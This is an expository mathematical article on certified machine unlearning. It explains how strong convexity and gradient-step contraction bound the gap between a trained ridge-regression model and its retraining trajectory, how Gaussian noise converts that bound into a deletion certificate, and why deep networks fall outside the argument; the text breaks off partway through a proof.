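# Why strong convexity and contraction make certified unlearning tractable for ridge regression, and why deep networks fall outside the argument

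## What certified unlearning promises

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training records from a machine-learning model after training has finished. Deleting a record from a database keeps it out of future models, but a model already trained on it still carries its effect in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) notes that this effect may be significant. In certified unlearning, the deletion procedure comes with a proof that the resulting model is very hard to distinguish from one trained without the deleted data.

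The demand for deletion arises in practice. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an e-mail in which the Biobank told one of them that some participants had withdrawn and wanted their data out of use. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, though it is less clear whether that right covers models trained on their data. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) cite a US case in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both users' data and the models and algorithms derived from it. Developers may also want to remove records that someone has poisoned or that infringe copyright.

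The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining records. This works, but training a modern model can take weeks and, Sekhari and colleagues estimate, resources worth millions, and another deletion request may arrive the next day. The records to delete form the forget set, and the records that stay form the retain set. An unlearning procedure starts from the existing model and tries to produce one as good as a model retrained on the retain set, using a small fraction of the time and money.

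### Training as minimisation

Most of the models in question come from empirical risk minimisation. Each training record consists of an input xⱼ and a target yⱼ, and a loss function ℓ measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts that target. Training looks for parameters that make the total loss small:

f(θ) = Σⱼ ℓ(θ; xⱼ, yⱼ)

Gradient descent is the usual way to look. The gradient ∇f(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm takes a step the other way, with a step size η, and repeats:

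θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇f(θₖ)

The loss is a sum over records, so its gradient is too. Every record contributes to the parameter update at every step, and later contributions depend on the parameters that earlier updates produced. This makes deletion difficult, because subtracting a record's last contribution would leave its indirect effects in place.

Ridge regression is the simplest serious example. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

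f(θ) = Σⱼ ½ (xⱼᵀθ − yⱼ)² + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is above zero, this loss has exactly one lowest point, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to it from any starting point.

A deep network passes its input through many layers, each a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function, and training usually adjusts the weights of all layers together. The loss as a function of those weights is not bowl-shaped and can have many valleys, so the valley a run ends up in depends on its starting point and the path it takes. Training often also includes techniques such as gradient clipping, which caps the length of a gradient.

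Deletion is trivial for some very simple models, such as Sekhari and colleagues' example of a model that is just an average. If five numbers average 6 and one of them, a 10, has to be removed, the developer subtracts it from the total of 30 and divides by four to get 5, the same result as retraining. Ridge regression has a comparable formula for removing a record, but the formula is correct only at the exact minimum of the training loss. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that gradient descent stopped after a finite number of steps has not reached that minimum, so the formula does not give the same result as retraining.

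### What counts as indistinguishable

Training often involves randomness, such as random starting weights or deliberately added noise, so the same data can produce different models. Ginart and colleagues therefore define deletion in terms of probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if the model after deletion has the same distribution as one trained on the retain set alone.

Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions be close. The usual measure of closeness has two parameters, ε and δ. Two random outputs P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

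Pr[P ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Q ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. One can read S as any test an observer might run on the released model, such as whether it predicts a certain patient's diagnosis with high confidence. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.72. A test that comes out positive 1% of the time for one of the two may then come out positive at most about 2.7% of the time for the other, plus δ. The δ is an allowance, normally tiny, for events where the ratio fails. Setting both parameters to zero gives exact unlearning back.

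Requiring the condition to hold with P and Q exchanged closes a gap in one-directional definitions. Ginart and colleagues sketched an approximate definition of this kind and noted that retraining might produce some models that deletion never would, so an observer who saw one would know that retraining had taken place. When the condition holds in both directions, retraining produces such models with probability at most δ.

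Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven ε and δ. Many approximate methods have no such proof. Fine-tuning on the retain set (training a little longer without the forget set) tends to erase what the model knew about the missing records, but Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) observe in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that it gives no guarantee by itself. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on keeping data out of models and removing it afterwards, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) divide approximate methods into those without certificates, those with certificates for convex losses and those with certificates for non-convex losses. The loss is convex for ridge regression but non-convex for a deep network trained end to end.

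### Two reference points

Certified unlearning requires the output of the unlearning procedure to be close to a reference, and the literature uses two different references. Let A be the training algorithm, U the unlearning procedure, D the full dataset, F the forget set and R the retain set.

Ginart and colleagues compare the unlearned model, U(A(D), F), with a model retrained from scratch, A(R). This is the natural reading of "as if the record had never been there", but it fails when training is deterministic. Plain gradient descent on R from a fixed starting point always yields the same parameter vector θ*. Let S = {θ*}. If the unlearning procedure adds continuous random noise, it has zero probability of producing exactly θ*, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. This requires δ = 1, which guarantees nothing, however close the unlearned model is to θ*. Removing the noise does not help,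 because two fixed vectors either coincide or can be told apart with certainty.

A developer could get round this by adding noise during training. Sekhari and colleagues object that every model would then lose accuracy to the noise, including those for which no deletion request ever comes in. They change the reference point instead. Their comparison runs the same two-stage procedure twice, once with the forget set and once without it:

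U(A(D), F) against U(A(R), ∅)

On the right-hand side, the algorithm trains on the retain set, receives an empty deletion request and still runs the unlearning stage. Both sides therefore include the noise from that stage, so the comparison is meaningful even if training is deterministic.

The second definition guarantees deletion but not accuracy. A procedure that answers every request by returning a vector of zeros satisfies it with ε and δ both zero, because the output is identical on both sides of the comparison. The same procedure would fail the first definition, where the reference is a properly trained model. Any result that uses the second definition therefore needs a separate measure of how good the released model is. Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity for this purpose as the largest number of records a procedure can delete while the expected loss on new data stays within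 0.01 of the best achievable.

Koloskova and colleagues use a single definition that covers both versions. It requires only that there exist a "certifying algorithm" that never sees the forget set and whose output is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the unlearned model. Retraining is one such algorithm, and the two-stage run on the retain set is another. Either way, the algorithm is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run it.

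### Why differential privacy costs more

The inequality with ε and δ comes from differential privacy, an older standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one person's record are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. The developer makes this promise before training, and it covers every possible dataset and record. A deletion request comes after training and concerns one model, one dataset and a forget set that the developer can inspect.

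A differentially private model already satisfies the unlearning guarantee. When someone asks for deletion, the developer can leave the model as it is, since it would have looked much the same without that person's data. Larger forget sets need a correspondingly stronger privacy guarantee. The noise that privacy requires reduces accuracy. For convex losses with suitably bounded derivatives, Sekhari and colleagues show that methods which ignore the identity of the deleted records can remove on the order of n/√d of them before accuracy suffers, where n is the number of records and d the number of parameters. A procedure that uses the deleted records can remove on the order of n/d^¼, which is ten times as many for a model with 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms.

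*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) argues that unlearning can use less noise than differential privacy because its definition compares two cases with the same retain set, which the definition of differential privacy does not. The noise therefore has to hide only the deleted records. The paper illustrates this with the median. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1 and the retained ones are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Adding one record, whatever its value, moves the median by at most 0.005. Differential privacy has to cover every dataset, including 0, 0, 1, where adding another 1 moves the median from 0 to 0.5. The noise has to scale with the largest possible movement, so differential privacy would need a hundred times more in this example. A differentially private algorithm cannot simply look at its data and choose less noise, because the amount of noise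 could reveal which dataset it had. In unlearning, the retain set is the same in both cases, so it can be used to set the same amount of noise for both.

Unlearning is a different guarantee from privacy. A certificate of unlearning protects people whose records have been deleted, but not those whose records remain. Ginart and colleagues note that an operation that prints the entire dataset could still support deletion, provided the deleted record no longer appears in the printout.

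### Certificates for a single request

The definitions so far require a single ε and δ to hold for all datasets and all forget sets up to a given size. But records differ in how much they changed the model. A record that the model predicted well throughout training barely changed the parameters, while an outlier may have changed them at every step. Benarroch and colleagues therefore define per-instance unlearning, which requires the inequality to hold only for the dataset and forget set at hand. The developer fixes ε and δ, then adds as much noise as that deletion needs.

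Heinzler and colleagues count this as a weaker guarantee than the standard one, because the standard reference run uses no information about the forget set. If the noise level depends on the deleted record, it cannot be calculated without access to that record. Benarroch and colleagues therefore apply the same calibrated procedure to both sides of the comparison. Their reference model never trains on the record but then receives an amount of noise chosen using it. The comparison is sound, but the noise level carries some information about what was deleted, and the certificate does not cover what an observer could learn from that level. Benarroch and colleagues calculate the privacy loss from that disclosure separately. The basic guarantee also does not directly cover a series of requests, or a comparison between forgetting one person and forgetting another.

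### One number in place of two

A procedure satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, on which a smaller ε requires a larger δ, so a single pair describes its guarantee incompletely and can be very misleading. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from private training. An attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data and accepts a 10% false alarm rate. The full curve shows that the attacker can detect at most 61% of the records that were in the data. From the pair at δ = 0.00001 alone, one could conclude only that the attacker can detect at most 99.95% of them.

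*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) introduced a definition that describes the curve with a single parameter, μ. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling its two possible outputs apart is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) or from the same distribution shifted by μ. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of up to 0.5 reasonably private and a μ of 1 borderline, and at 6 almost no guarantee remains.

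This measure suits unlearning because of how Gaussian noise behaves. Take two parameter vectors a distance r apart and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both. Telling the results apart is then exactly as hard as the test with μ = r/σ. Converting back to the familiar pair is also exact. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if and only if it satisfies (ε, δ) for every ε ≥ 0 with

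δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

When ε = 1 and μ = 0.268, the first term is Φ(−3.597), about 0.000161, and the second is 2.718 times Φ(−3.865), about 0.000151. The difference is 0.00001, so the common target of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, which Gomez and colleagues also list. This leaves an observer with very little evidence of the deleted record's influence. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would detect that influence about 8.4% of the time.

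With μ = 0.268, the developer must set the noise level σ to about 3.7 times r. An older and simpler rule, σ = r·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, requires about 4.8 times r for the same target, so the exact conversion reduces the noise by nearly a quarter.

The guarantee then depends on r, the distance between the model the developer has and the one the same algorithm would have reached without the forget set. The sequence of parameters leading to that second model is called the retraining trajectory. Both runs start from the same point. At each step the deleted record pushes only the original run, and the rest of the training may then widen the gap or, if the steps contract, narrow it. Computing the second run would give r exactly, but that is the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The developer therefore needs a provable upper bound on r, using only the data, the trained model and whatever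 information was saved during training.

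## How strong convexity and smoothness make gradient steps contract

To bound this distance, we can start with one gradient step, applied to two different parameter vectors using the same data. On a bowl-shaped loss, the step moves both vectors towards the bottom and usually brings them closer together. If the bowl is nearly flat in some direction, they hardly get closer in that direction. If it is very steep, a long step can carry both past the bottom and leave them farther apart. Two constants, the least and greatest curvature of the loss, limit how much the distance can change.

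### Measuring curvature

For a loss f with one parameter, curvature is the second derivative. With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Hessian ∇²f(θ), and the curvature along a unit vector v is vᵀ∇²f(θ)v. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which it multiplies by a number called the eigenvalue. The curvature in every direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

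A loss is strongly convex with constant m > 0 if every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least m at every θ. It is smooth with constant L if no eigenvalue exceeds L in absolute value at any θ, so the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive these eigenvalue conditions from definitions that do not need second derivatives. If a loss has both properties, all eigenvalues of its Hessian lie between m and L at every θ.

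Some familiar convex losses are not strongly convex. One example is the loss for logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome. With a single record whose only feature equals 1, the second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at θ = 0 but only about 0.00005 at θ = 10, and it approaches zero as θ grows, so no positive m works for all θ. Adding the ridge penalty (λ/2)θ² raises the second derivative by λ at every point, so the curvature then lies between λ and λ + 0.25. More generally, Garrigos and Gower prove that adding (m/2)‖θ‖² to any convex function makes it strongly convex with constant m.

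### The contraction proof

Let φ(θ) = θ − η∇f(θ) be the result of one gradient step from θ. For any two vectors θ and θ′,

‖φ(θ) − φ(θ′)‖ ≤ c ‖θ − θ′‖, where c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηL|)

The proof is short. The Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes, so integrating it along the straight line from θ′ to θ gives the total change:

∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′) = H (θ − θ′)

Here H is the average of the Hessian along that line. In any direction, the curvature of H is an average of numbers between m and L, so the eigenvalues of H lie between m and L as well. Substituting into the definition of φ gives

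φ(θ) − φ(θ′) = (I − ηH)(θ − θ′)

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of I − ηH are the numbers 1 − ηh, one for each eigenvalue h of H, and a symmetric matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. As h runs from m to L, 1 − ηh falls in a straight line, so its absolute value is greatest at one end or the other. The larger of the two end values is c.

An appendix to *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) contains a similar proof for m = 0, but it uses the Hessian at one point on the line instead of the average. With several parameters, such a point may not exist, and using the average avoids this problem.

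Some textbook versions give a looser bound. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, first proves the factor √(1 − ηm) for steps up to 1/L and leaves the sharper eigenvalue argument as an exercise. The difference compounds with each step. If ηm = 0.1, the two factors are 0.949 and 0.9. After 100 steps, the looser bound is about 0.5% of the original distance, and the sharper one is about 0.003%.

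### Which step sizes contract

The factor c depends on the step size as well as on the loss. With m = 1 and L = 10, it takes these values:

| Step size η | Factor in the flattest direction | Factor in the steepest direction | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 = 1/L | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.182 = 2/(L + m) | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 0.2 = 2/L | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

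At η = 1/L, the factor is 1 − ηm = 1 − m/L. No direction overshoots at this step size, and Benarroch and colleagues use it throughout their analysis. The best step is 2/(L + m), as *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) notes, because it shrinks the error equally in the flattest and steepest directions, giving c = (L − m)/(L + m). With longer steps, the steepest direction determines the factor, which reaches 1 at η = 2/L.

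When the step size η exceeds 2/L, the guarantee no longer holds, and on a quadratic loss the distance between two vectors can grow. With η = 0.25, each step multiplies their difference in a direction with curvature 10 by −1.5, so both vectors overshoot the minimum and end up 1.5 times as far apart in that direction.

A convex loss that is not strongly convex has m = 0. The flattest direction then contributes a factor of 1, so c = 1 for any step size up to 2/L. Distances do not grow, but in some directions they may never shrink. The privacy analysis in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024) relies on both properties: gradient steps contract distances by a factor of c when the loss is strongly convex, and do not increase them when it is convex.

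If the loss is smooth but not convex, some Hessian eigenvalues can be as low as −L, and the smallest factor that holds for all such losses is 1 + ηL. Gradient steps move nearby vectors apart along directions of negative curvature. The loss of a deep network trained end to end is, at best, smooth but not convex.

### The ridge penalty guarantees a factor below 1

For ridge regression, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs xⱼᵀ, and y the vector of targets. The gradient is (XᵀX + λI)θ − Xᵀy, so a gradient step is

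θₖ₊₁ = Mθₖ + ηXᵀy, where M = I − η(XᵀX + λI)

The Hessian is XᵀX + λI, which does not depend on θ, so the average in the proof is the Hessian itself. If we take a gradient step from two parameter vectors using the same data, the term ηXᵀy cancels and the new difference between them is exactly M times the old one.

The curvature of XᵀX in a direction v is ‖Xv‖², which is never negative. The penalty adds λ, so every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ whatever the data, and the contraction factor 1 − ηλ holds for any step size η up to 1/L. The data usually add curvature too, but this is not guaranteed. Garrigos and Gower show that without the penalty, the squared loss is strongly convex only if the columns of X are linearly independent. The columns cannot be independent when there are more features than records.

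A deletion can also make the loss without a penalty lose strong convexity. Suppose one feature is zero in every record except the deleted one. The retain set then has no influence on that feature's weight, so without a penalty, further training on the retain set would leave the weight where the deleted record had pushed it. With the penalty, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ.

Deleting a record subtracts xᵢxᵢᵀ from XᵀX, which can lower the eigenvalues but never raise them. A step short enough for the full dataset is therefore short enough for any retain set, so the developer can use c = 1 − ηλ without knowing which record will be deleted.

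How far this factor is below 1 depends on the scale of the inputs relative to λ, so gradient steps can contract very slowly even on a strongly convex problem. Benarroch and colleagues give an example with 38,400 records, inputs of length at most 1 and λ = 3,840. L is then at most 42,240, and a step size of 1/42,240 gives a factor of about 0.91. In their experiment on estimating depth from photographs, ηλ adds up to only about 0.8 over 800 steps, an average of about 0.001 per step, which gives a guaranteed factor of about 0.999.

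### The gap between the two runs

So far both vectors have taken their steps with the same data. The actual run and the retraining trajectory use different data, because the deleted record takes part only in the first. Let θₖ be the parameters of the actual run after k steps, θ′ₖ those of the retraining trajectory, and dₖ the distance between them. Both start from the same point, so d₀ = 0. Write φ_D for a gradient step on the full dataset and φ_R for a step on the retain set. Adding and subtracting φ_R(θₖ) splits the new difference in two:

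θₖ₊₁ − θ′ₖ₊₁ = [φ_D(θₖ) − φ_R(θₖ)] + [φ_R(θₖ) − φ_R(θ′ₖ)]

The first bracket compares two steps from the same vector with different data. Everything cancels except the deleted record's own contribution, −η∇ℓᵢ(θₖ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that record. Its length, Δₖ = η‖∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)‖, is the sensitivity at step k. The second bracket compares two steps from different vectors with the same data, so contraction applies and its length is at most c·dₖ. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives

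dₖ₊₁ ≤ c·dₖ + Δₖ

Applying this repeatedly from d₀ = 0 gives d₁ ≤ Δ₀, then d₂ ≤ cΔ₀ + Δ₁, then d₃ ≤ c²Δ₀ + cΔ₁ + Δ₂. After T steps,

d_T ≤ cᵀ⁻¹Δ₀ + cᵀ⁻²Δ₁ + … + cΔ_(T−2) + Δ_(T−1)

The deleted record pushes the actual run at every step, and each later step shrinks the effect of earlier pushes. With c = 0.9, the effect of a push shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. With c = 0.999, as in the depth experiment, about 45% of the effect remains after 800 steps.

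The developer can compute this bound without retraining because it does not contain the vectors θ′ₖ. The sensitivities depend on the actual run, which the developer has to compute anyway, and c comes from the curvature of the loss. The bound avoids θ′ₖ because of the term the proof adds and subtracts. Using φ_D(θ′ₖ) instead would have given an equally correct inequality, but with the sensitivity evaluated at θ′ₖ, which the developer does not know.

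For ridge regression, the sensitivity is η‖xᵢ‖ · |xᵢᵀθₖ − yᵢ|, the step size times the length of the input times the prediction error. When training is deterministic, Benarroch and colleagues keep a running number for each record. At every step they multiply it by c and add the new sensitivity, so each record's bound is ready when a deletion request arrives. For a forget set of several records, the sensitivity is η times the length of their summed gradients. If the developer did not track that group during training, the sum of the records' separate bounds is also a valid bound, though it may be larger than necessary.

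The first bracket reduces to one gradient because the loss is a sum over records. If the loss were an average, deleting one of n records would also change the weight of all the others. The push would then be η/n times the difference between the deleted record's gradient and the average gradient of the rest. If no gradient is longer than G, the length of this push is at most 2ηG/n.

An earlier form of the recursion appears in *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), which studies why trained models work on new data. The paper tracks the distance between two runs whose datasets differ in one example. It assumes a fixed limit on the length of every gradient and uses that limit to bound each push. This is enough to show that the runs stay close in general, but it gives every record the same bound. Measuring the gradients on the actual run gives a smaller bound for a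 record that the model predicted well throughout.

### Three points and three steps

A one-parameter model that predicts y as θx illustrates all of this numerically, using the data points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 2). We set λ = 1 and η = 0.1, start at θ = 0, and delete the point (1, 2) after three steps.

On the full dataset the gradient is 7θ − 9, where the 7 is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 1, plus 1 from the penalty. A step takes θ to 0.3θ + 0.9. On the retain set the gradient is 6θ − 7, and a step takes θ to 0.4θ + 0.7. The sensitivity is 0.1 · |θₖ − 2|, where θₖ is the iterate from the actual run.

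| Steps taken | Actual run | Retraining trajectory | Gap | Sensitivity of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 1.251 | 1.092 | 0.159 | |

The true contraction factor for the retain set is 0.4, which gives a bound of 0.16 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.11 + 0.083 = 0.159, exactly equal to the gap. λ alone guarantees only a factor of 1 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.9, which gives 0.81 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.11 + 0.083 = 0.344, more than twice the gap. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the factor is 1, so the sensitivities from earlier steps don't shrink and the bound is the sum of all the sensitivities, 0.393.

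The proof applies contraction to φ_R, the step on the retain set, which has less curvature than the full dataset because a point is missing. A step on the full dataset contracts by a factor of 0.3, but using that factor would give 0.134, which is less than the true gap and so not a valid bound. Benarroch and colleagues note that only the retain-set step has to contract for the accounting to work. The factor 1 − ηλ is safe here because it holds for both steps.

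With more than one parameter, the bound normally exceeds the gap even if c is as small as possible. This is partly because c has to hold in every direction, including the one that contracts most slowly, while the deleted record may have pushed the parameters mostly in directions that contract quickly. The bound also adds up the lengths of the pushes as though they all pointed the same way. The example has only one parameter, and every push is upwards because θₖ stays below 2, so with the smallest possible c the bound equals the gap.

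### How the gap behaves in long runs

The factor c matters more as the number of steps grows. Suppose every push has the same size s. With c = 0.9, the bound is 8.8s after 20 steps and never exceeds 10s. With c = 1, it is 20s after 20 steps and keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. For a smooth non-convex loss with η = 1/L, the factor is 2, and the bound after 20 steps is more than a million times s. Mu and Klabjan (2026) describe the same three patterns in *Descend or Rewind?*, where they treat the original run as training on the retain set with a disturbance at every step. The two runs stay close for strongly convex losses, may drift apart linearly for convex ones, and may diverge exponentially for non-convex ones. Exponential divergence is a worst case, and real runs may separate far less, but a certificate can rely only on a proven bound.

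If the norm of the deleted record's gradient never exceeds G during training, the record directly shifts the parameters by at most ηG at each step. For a strongly convex loss with c = 1 − ηm, the weighted sum of these shifts is less than ηG/(1 − c) = G/m. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps or the step size, and it halves when the curvature m doubles.

### One minimum, and how far a deletion moves it

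Contraction also explains why a strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so a gradient step leaves it in place. A step therefore keeps the distance between any two minima unchanged, but it also multiplies that distance by at most c, which is below 1, so the distance must be zero. A minimum exists because each step of gradient descent is at most c times as long as the one before, so the iterates converge to a point where the gradient is zero. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) derives both conclusions from Banach's fixed-point theorem, the general result about contractions.

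A falling loss does not guarantee that two runs of gradient descent approach each other. Under a weaker condition than strong convexity, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Gradient descent then still reduces the loss at a geometric rate. Garrigos and Gower show that the squared loss satisfies this inequality even without a ridge penalty. But if two features are identical, any split of the weight between them gives the same predictions, so there is a line of minima. Two runs can reach different points on that line and remain a fixed distance apart, and the unlearning certificate has to account for that distance.

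The same curvature limits how far a deletion can move the minimum. Let θ* be the minimum on the full dataset and θ*_R the minimum on the retain set. At θ* the full gradient is zero, so the gradient of the retain loss there must be −∇ℓᵢ(θ*), which balances the deleted record's contribution. At θ*_R the gradient of the retain loss is zero. Strong convexity, in a form that Chewi derives, requires the gradient to change by at least m times the distance between two points. Therefore

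‖θ* − θ*_R‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓᵢ(θ*)‖ / m

In the example, deleting the point moves the minimum from 9/7 ≈ 1.286 to 7/6 ≈ 1.167, a distance of 0.119. This equals the length of the deleted point's gradient at the old minimum, 0.714, divided by the retain set's curvature, 6. With only the guaranteed curvature λ = 1, the bound on this distance would be 0.714.

After a deletion, *Descent-to-Delete* starts from the existing model, takes enough gradient steps to come close to the new minimum, and then adds noise to mask the remaining distance. According to Mu and Klabjan, the original proof that the old and new minima are close assumed bounded gradients as well as strong convexity, a combination they call highly constrained. Under strong convexity, the gradient's norm is at least m times the distance from the minimum, so no fixed bound can hold over the whole parameter space. The recursion only requires the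 gradients measured along an actual run to be finite, which they always are.

The gap between two unfinished runs can also be larger than the shift of the minimum. In the example, the runs are 0.2 apart after one step and 0.159 apart after three, and the gap approaches the shift of the minimum, 0.119, as training continues. Noise calibrated to 0.119 would be a quarter too small for the model after three steps.

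## How contraction and noise become a deletion certificate

A bound on the gap becomes a certificate once the developer adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the gap. The crudest method adds the noise directly to the trained model. In the three-point example, the gap after three steps is 0.159, and the target of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 corresponds to μ = 0.268, so the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.159/0.268, or about 0.59. The parameter is only 1.251, so this much noise would ruin the model. Practical methods shrink the gap with gradient steps on the retain set and add the noise during or after those steps.

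### Gradient steps first, then noise once

In *Descent-to-Delete*, the developer takes K gradient steps on the retain set, then adds the noise only once, just before publishing the result. A retrained model would get the same noise before publication, so the definition compares two noisy models.

The proof measures distances from the minimum of the retain loss. Suppose training ended within ρ of the old minimum, and let G be the length of the deleted record's gradient there. The deletion moves the minimum by at most G/m, so the trained model starts at most ρ + G/m from the new minimum. After K steps on the retain set, this distance is at most c^K(ρ + G/m). A model retrained to the same accuracy also lies within ρ of the new minimum. Once K is large enough to bring the trained model within ρ too, the two models are at most 2ρ apart, and noise with standard deviation 2ρ/μ hides the difference.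 With c = 0.9, G/m = 1 and ρ = 0.01, this takes 44 steps and a standard deviation of about 0.075. Without those steps, the two models could be 1.02 apart, and the standard deviation would have to be about 3.8.

The developer may want to keep the noise-free model as a better starting point for the next deletion. *Descent-to-Delete* calls such a model secret state, because the guarantee covers only what the developer publishes. The paper calls a method perfect if the guarantee also covers everything the developer saves. For strongly convex losses, the method can meet this standard if the number of steps grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of parameters.

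The argument also works without going through the minimum. If both runs take K more steps on the retain set from their current positions, the gap between them shrinks from d_T to at most c^K·d_T. In the three-point example, two noise-free steps with the true factor of 0.4 reduce 0.159 to 0.025, and noise of 0.095 is then enough. With the factor of 0.9 that λ alone guarantees, the bound falls only from 0.344 to 0.279, and the noise has to be 1.04.

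### Later noise hides earlier influence

Noisy gradient descent, also called Langevin training, adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Suppose two runs start a distance r apart and take K steps on the same data, each followed by noise with standard deviation σ. If the gradient steps left the model unchanged, the final model would be the starting point plus K independent noise terms. Their sum has standard deviation σ√K, so telling the two runs apart would be the test with μ = r/(σ√K).

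Real gradient steps distort the distribution, so after a few of them it is no longer Gaussian and has no convenient formula. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* proves that μ = r/(σ√K) is still a valid bound for any sequence of steps that never increase the distance between points, since the worst case is a gradient step that leaves every point where it is. The proof starts with the distance between two points and converts it, step by step, into a measure of how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart.

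When training processes one record at a time, the result implies that noise added after a record's own step also helps hide that record. With n records, the first one processed has only 1/n of the privacy loss of the last, measured by a divergence proportional to μ². For 10,000 records, μ is therefore 100 times smaller for the first record than for the last. This holds even if the order of the records is public and the noise at each step is too small to protect anyone by itself. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) extends the setting to steps on randomly chosen batches and to algorithms that project the parameters back into a fixed region.

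The intermediate models must stay hidden, however, because later noise does not protect a record from an observer who saw the model right after that record's step. Averaging the iterates, a common technique in optimisation, can also undo the amplification. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the first k steps leave the parameters unchanged and every later step resets them to zero, with noise added at each step. The last iterate does not depend on the starting point, but the sum of the iterates contains k copies of it. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, the average gives μ ≈ 0.27 r/σ, compared with a bound of 0.03 r/σ for the last iterate.

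### A third process between the two runs

Deletion involves more than an initial gap between two runs, because the deleted record affects every training step and some of the noise may be added during training. Bok and colleagues handle this with a third process that starts equal to one run and ends equal to the other. Benarroch and colleagues adapt this argument to a model that trains for T steps on the full dataset and then unlearns for K steps on the retain set.

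Write φ_R for a gradient step on the retain set, and φₖ for the step that the actual run takes at time k, which uses the full dataset during training and the retain set afterwards. The actual run and the retraining trajectory are

θₖ₊₁ = φₖ(θₖ) + Zₖ₊₁

θ′ₖ₊₁ = φ_R(θ′ₖ) + Z′ₖ₊₁

where Zₖ₊₁ and Z′ₖ₊₁ are independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σₖ in every coordinate. The auxiliary process u starts at the same point as both runs and mixes their updates:

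uₖ₊₁ = wₖ₊₁ φₖ(θₖ) + (1 − wₖ₊₁) φ_R(uₖ) + Zₖ₊₁

The weights w are used only in the proof. They can take any values from 0 to 1, except that the last must be 1 so that u ends exactly on the actual run. The certificate therefore follows from a bound on how easily an observer can tell the endpoint of u from the endpoint of the retraining trajectory.

The proof first bounds the distance between the actual run and u. Both receive the same noise Zₖ₊₁, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

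θₖ₊₁ − uₖ₊₁ = (1 − wₖ₊₁)[φₖ(θₖ) − φ_R(uₖ)]

The bracket is the difference between two steps from different points on different data. If zₖ bounds the distance between θₖ and uₖ, the bracket's length is at most c·zₖ + Δₖ, by the same argument that gave the recursion for the gap. The weight divides this length into a part that the process closes now and a part that it leaves for later:

pₖ₊₁ = wₖ₊₁(c·zₖ + Δₖ) and zₖ₊₁ = (1 − wₖ₊₁)(c·zₖ + Δₖ)

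The proof then compares u with the retraining trajectory. At each step both apply φ_R to their own position and add noise of the same size, but u also moves by an extra shift of length at most pₖ₊₁. Applying the same map to both cannot make them easier to tell apart. The shift can, but the noise partly hides it, so it costs at most pₖ₊₁/σₖ. Under Gaussian differential privacy the squares of such costs add up, which gives

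μ² = Σₖ (pₖ₊₁/σₖ)²

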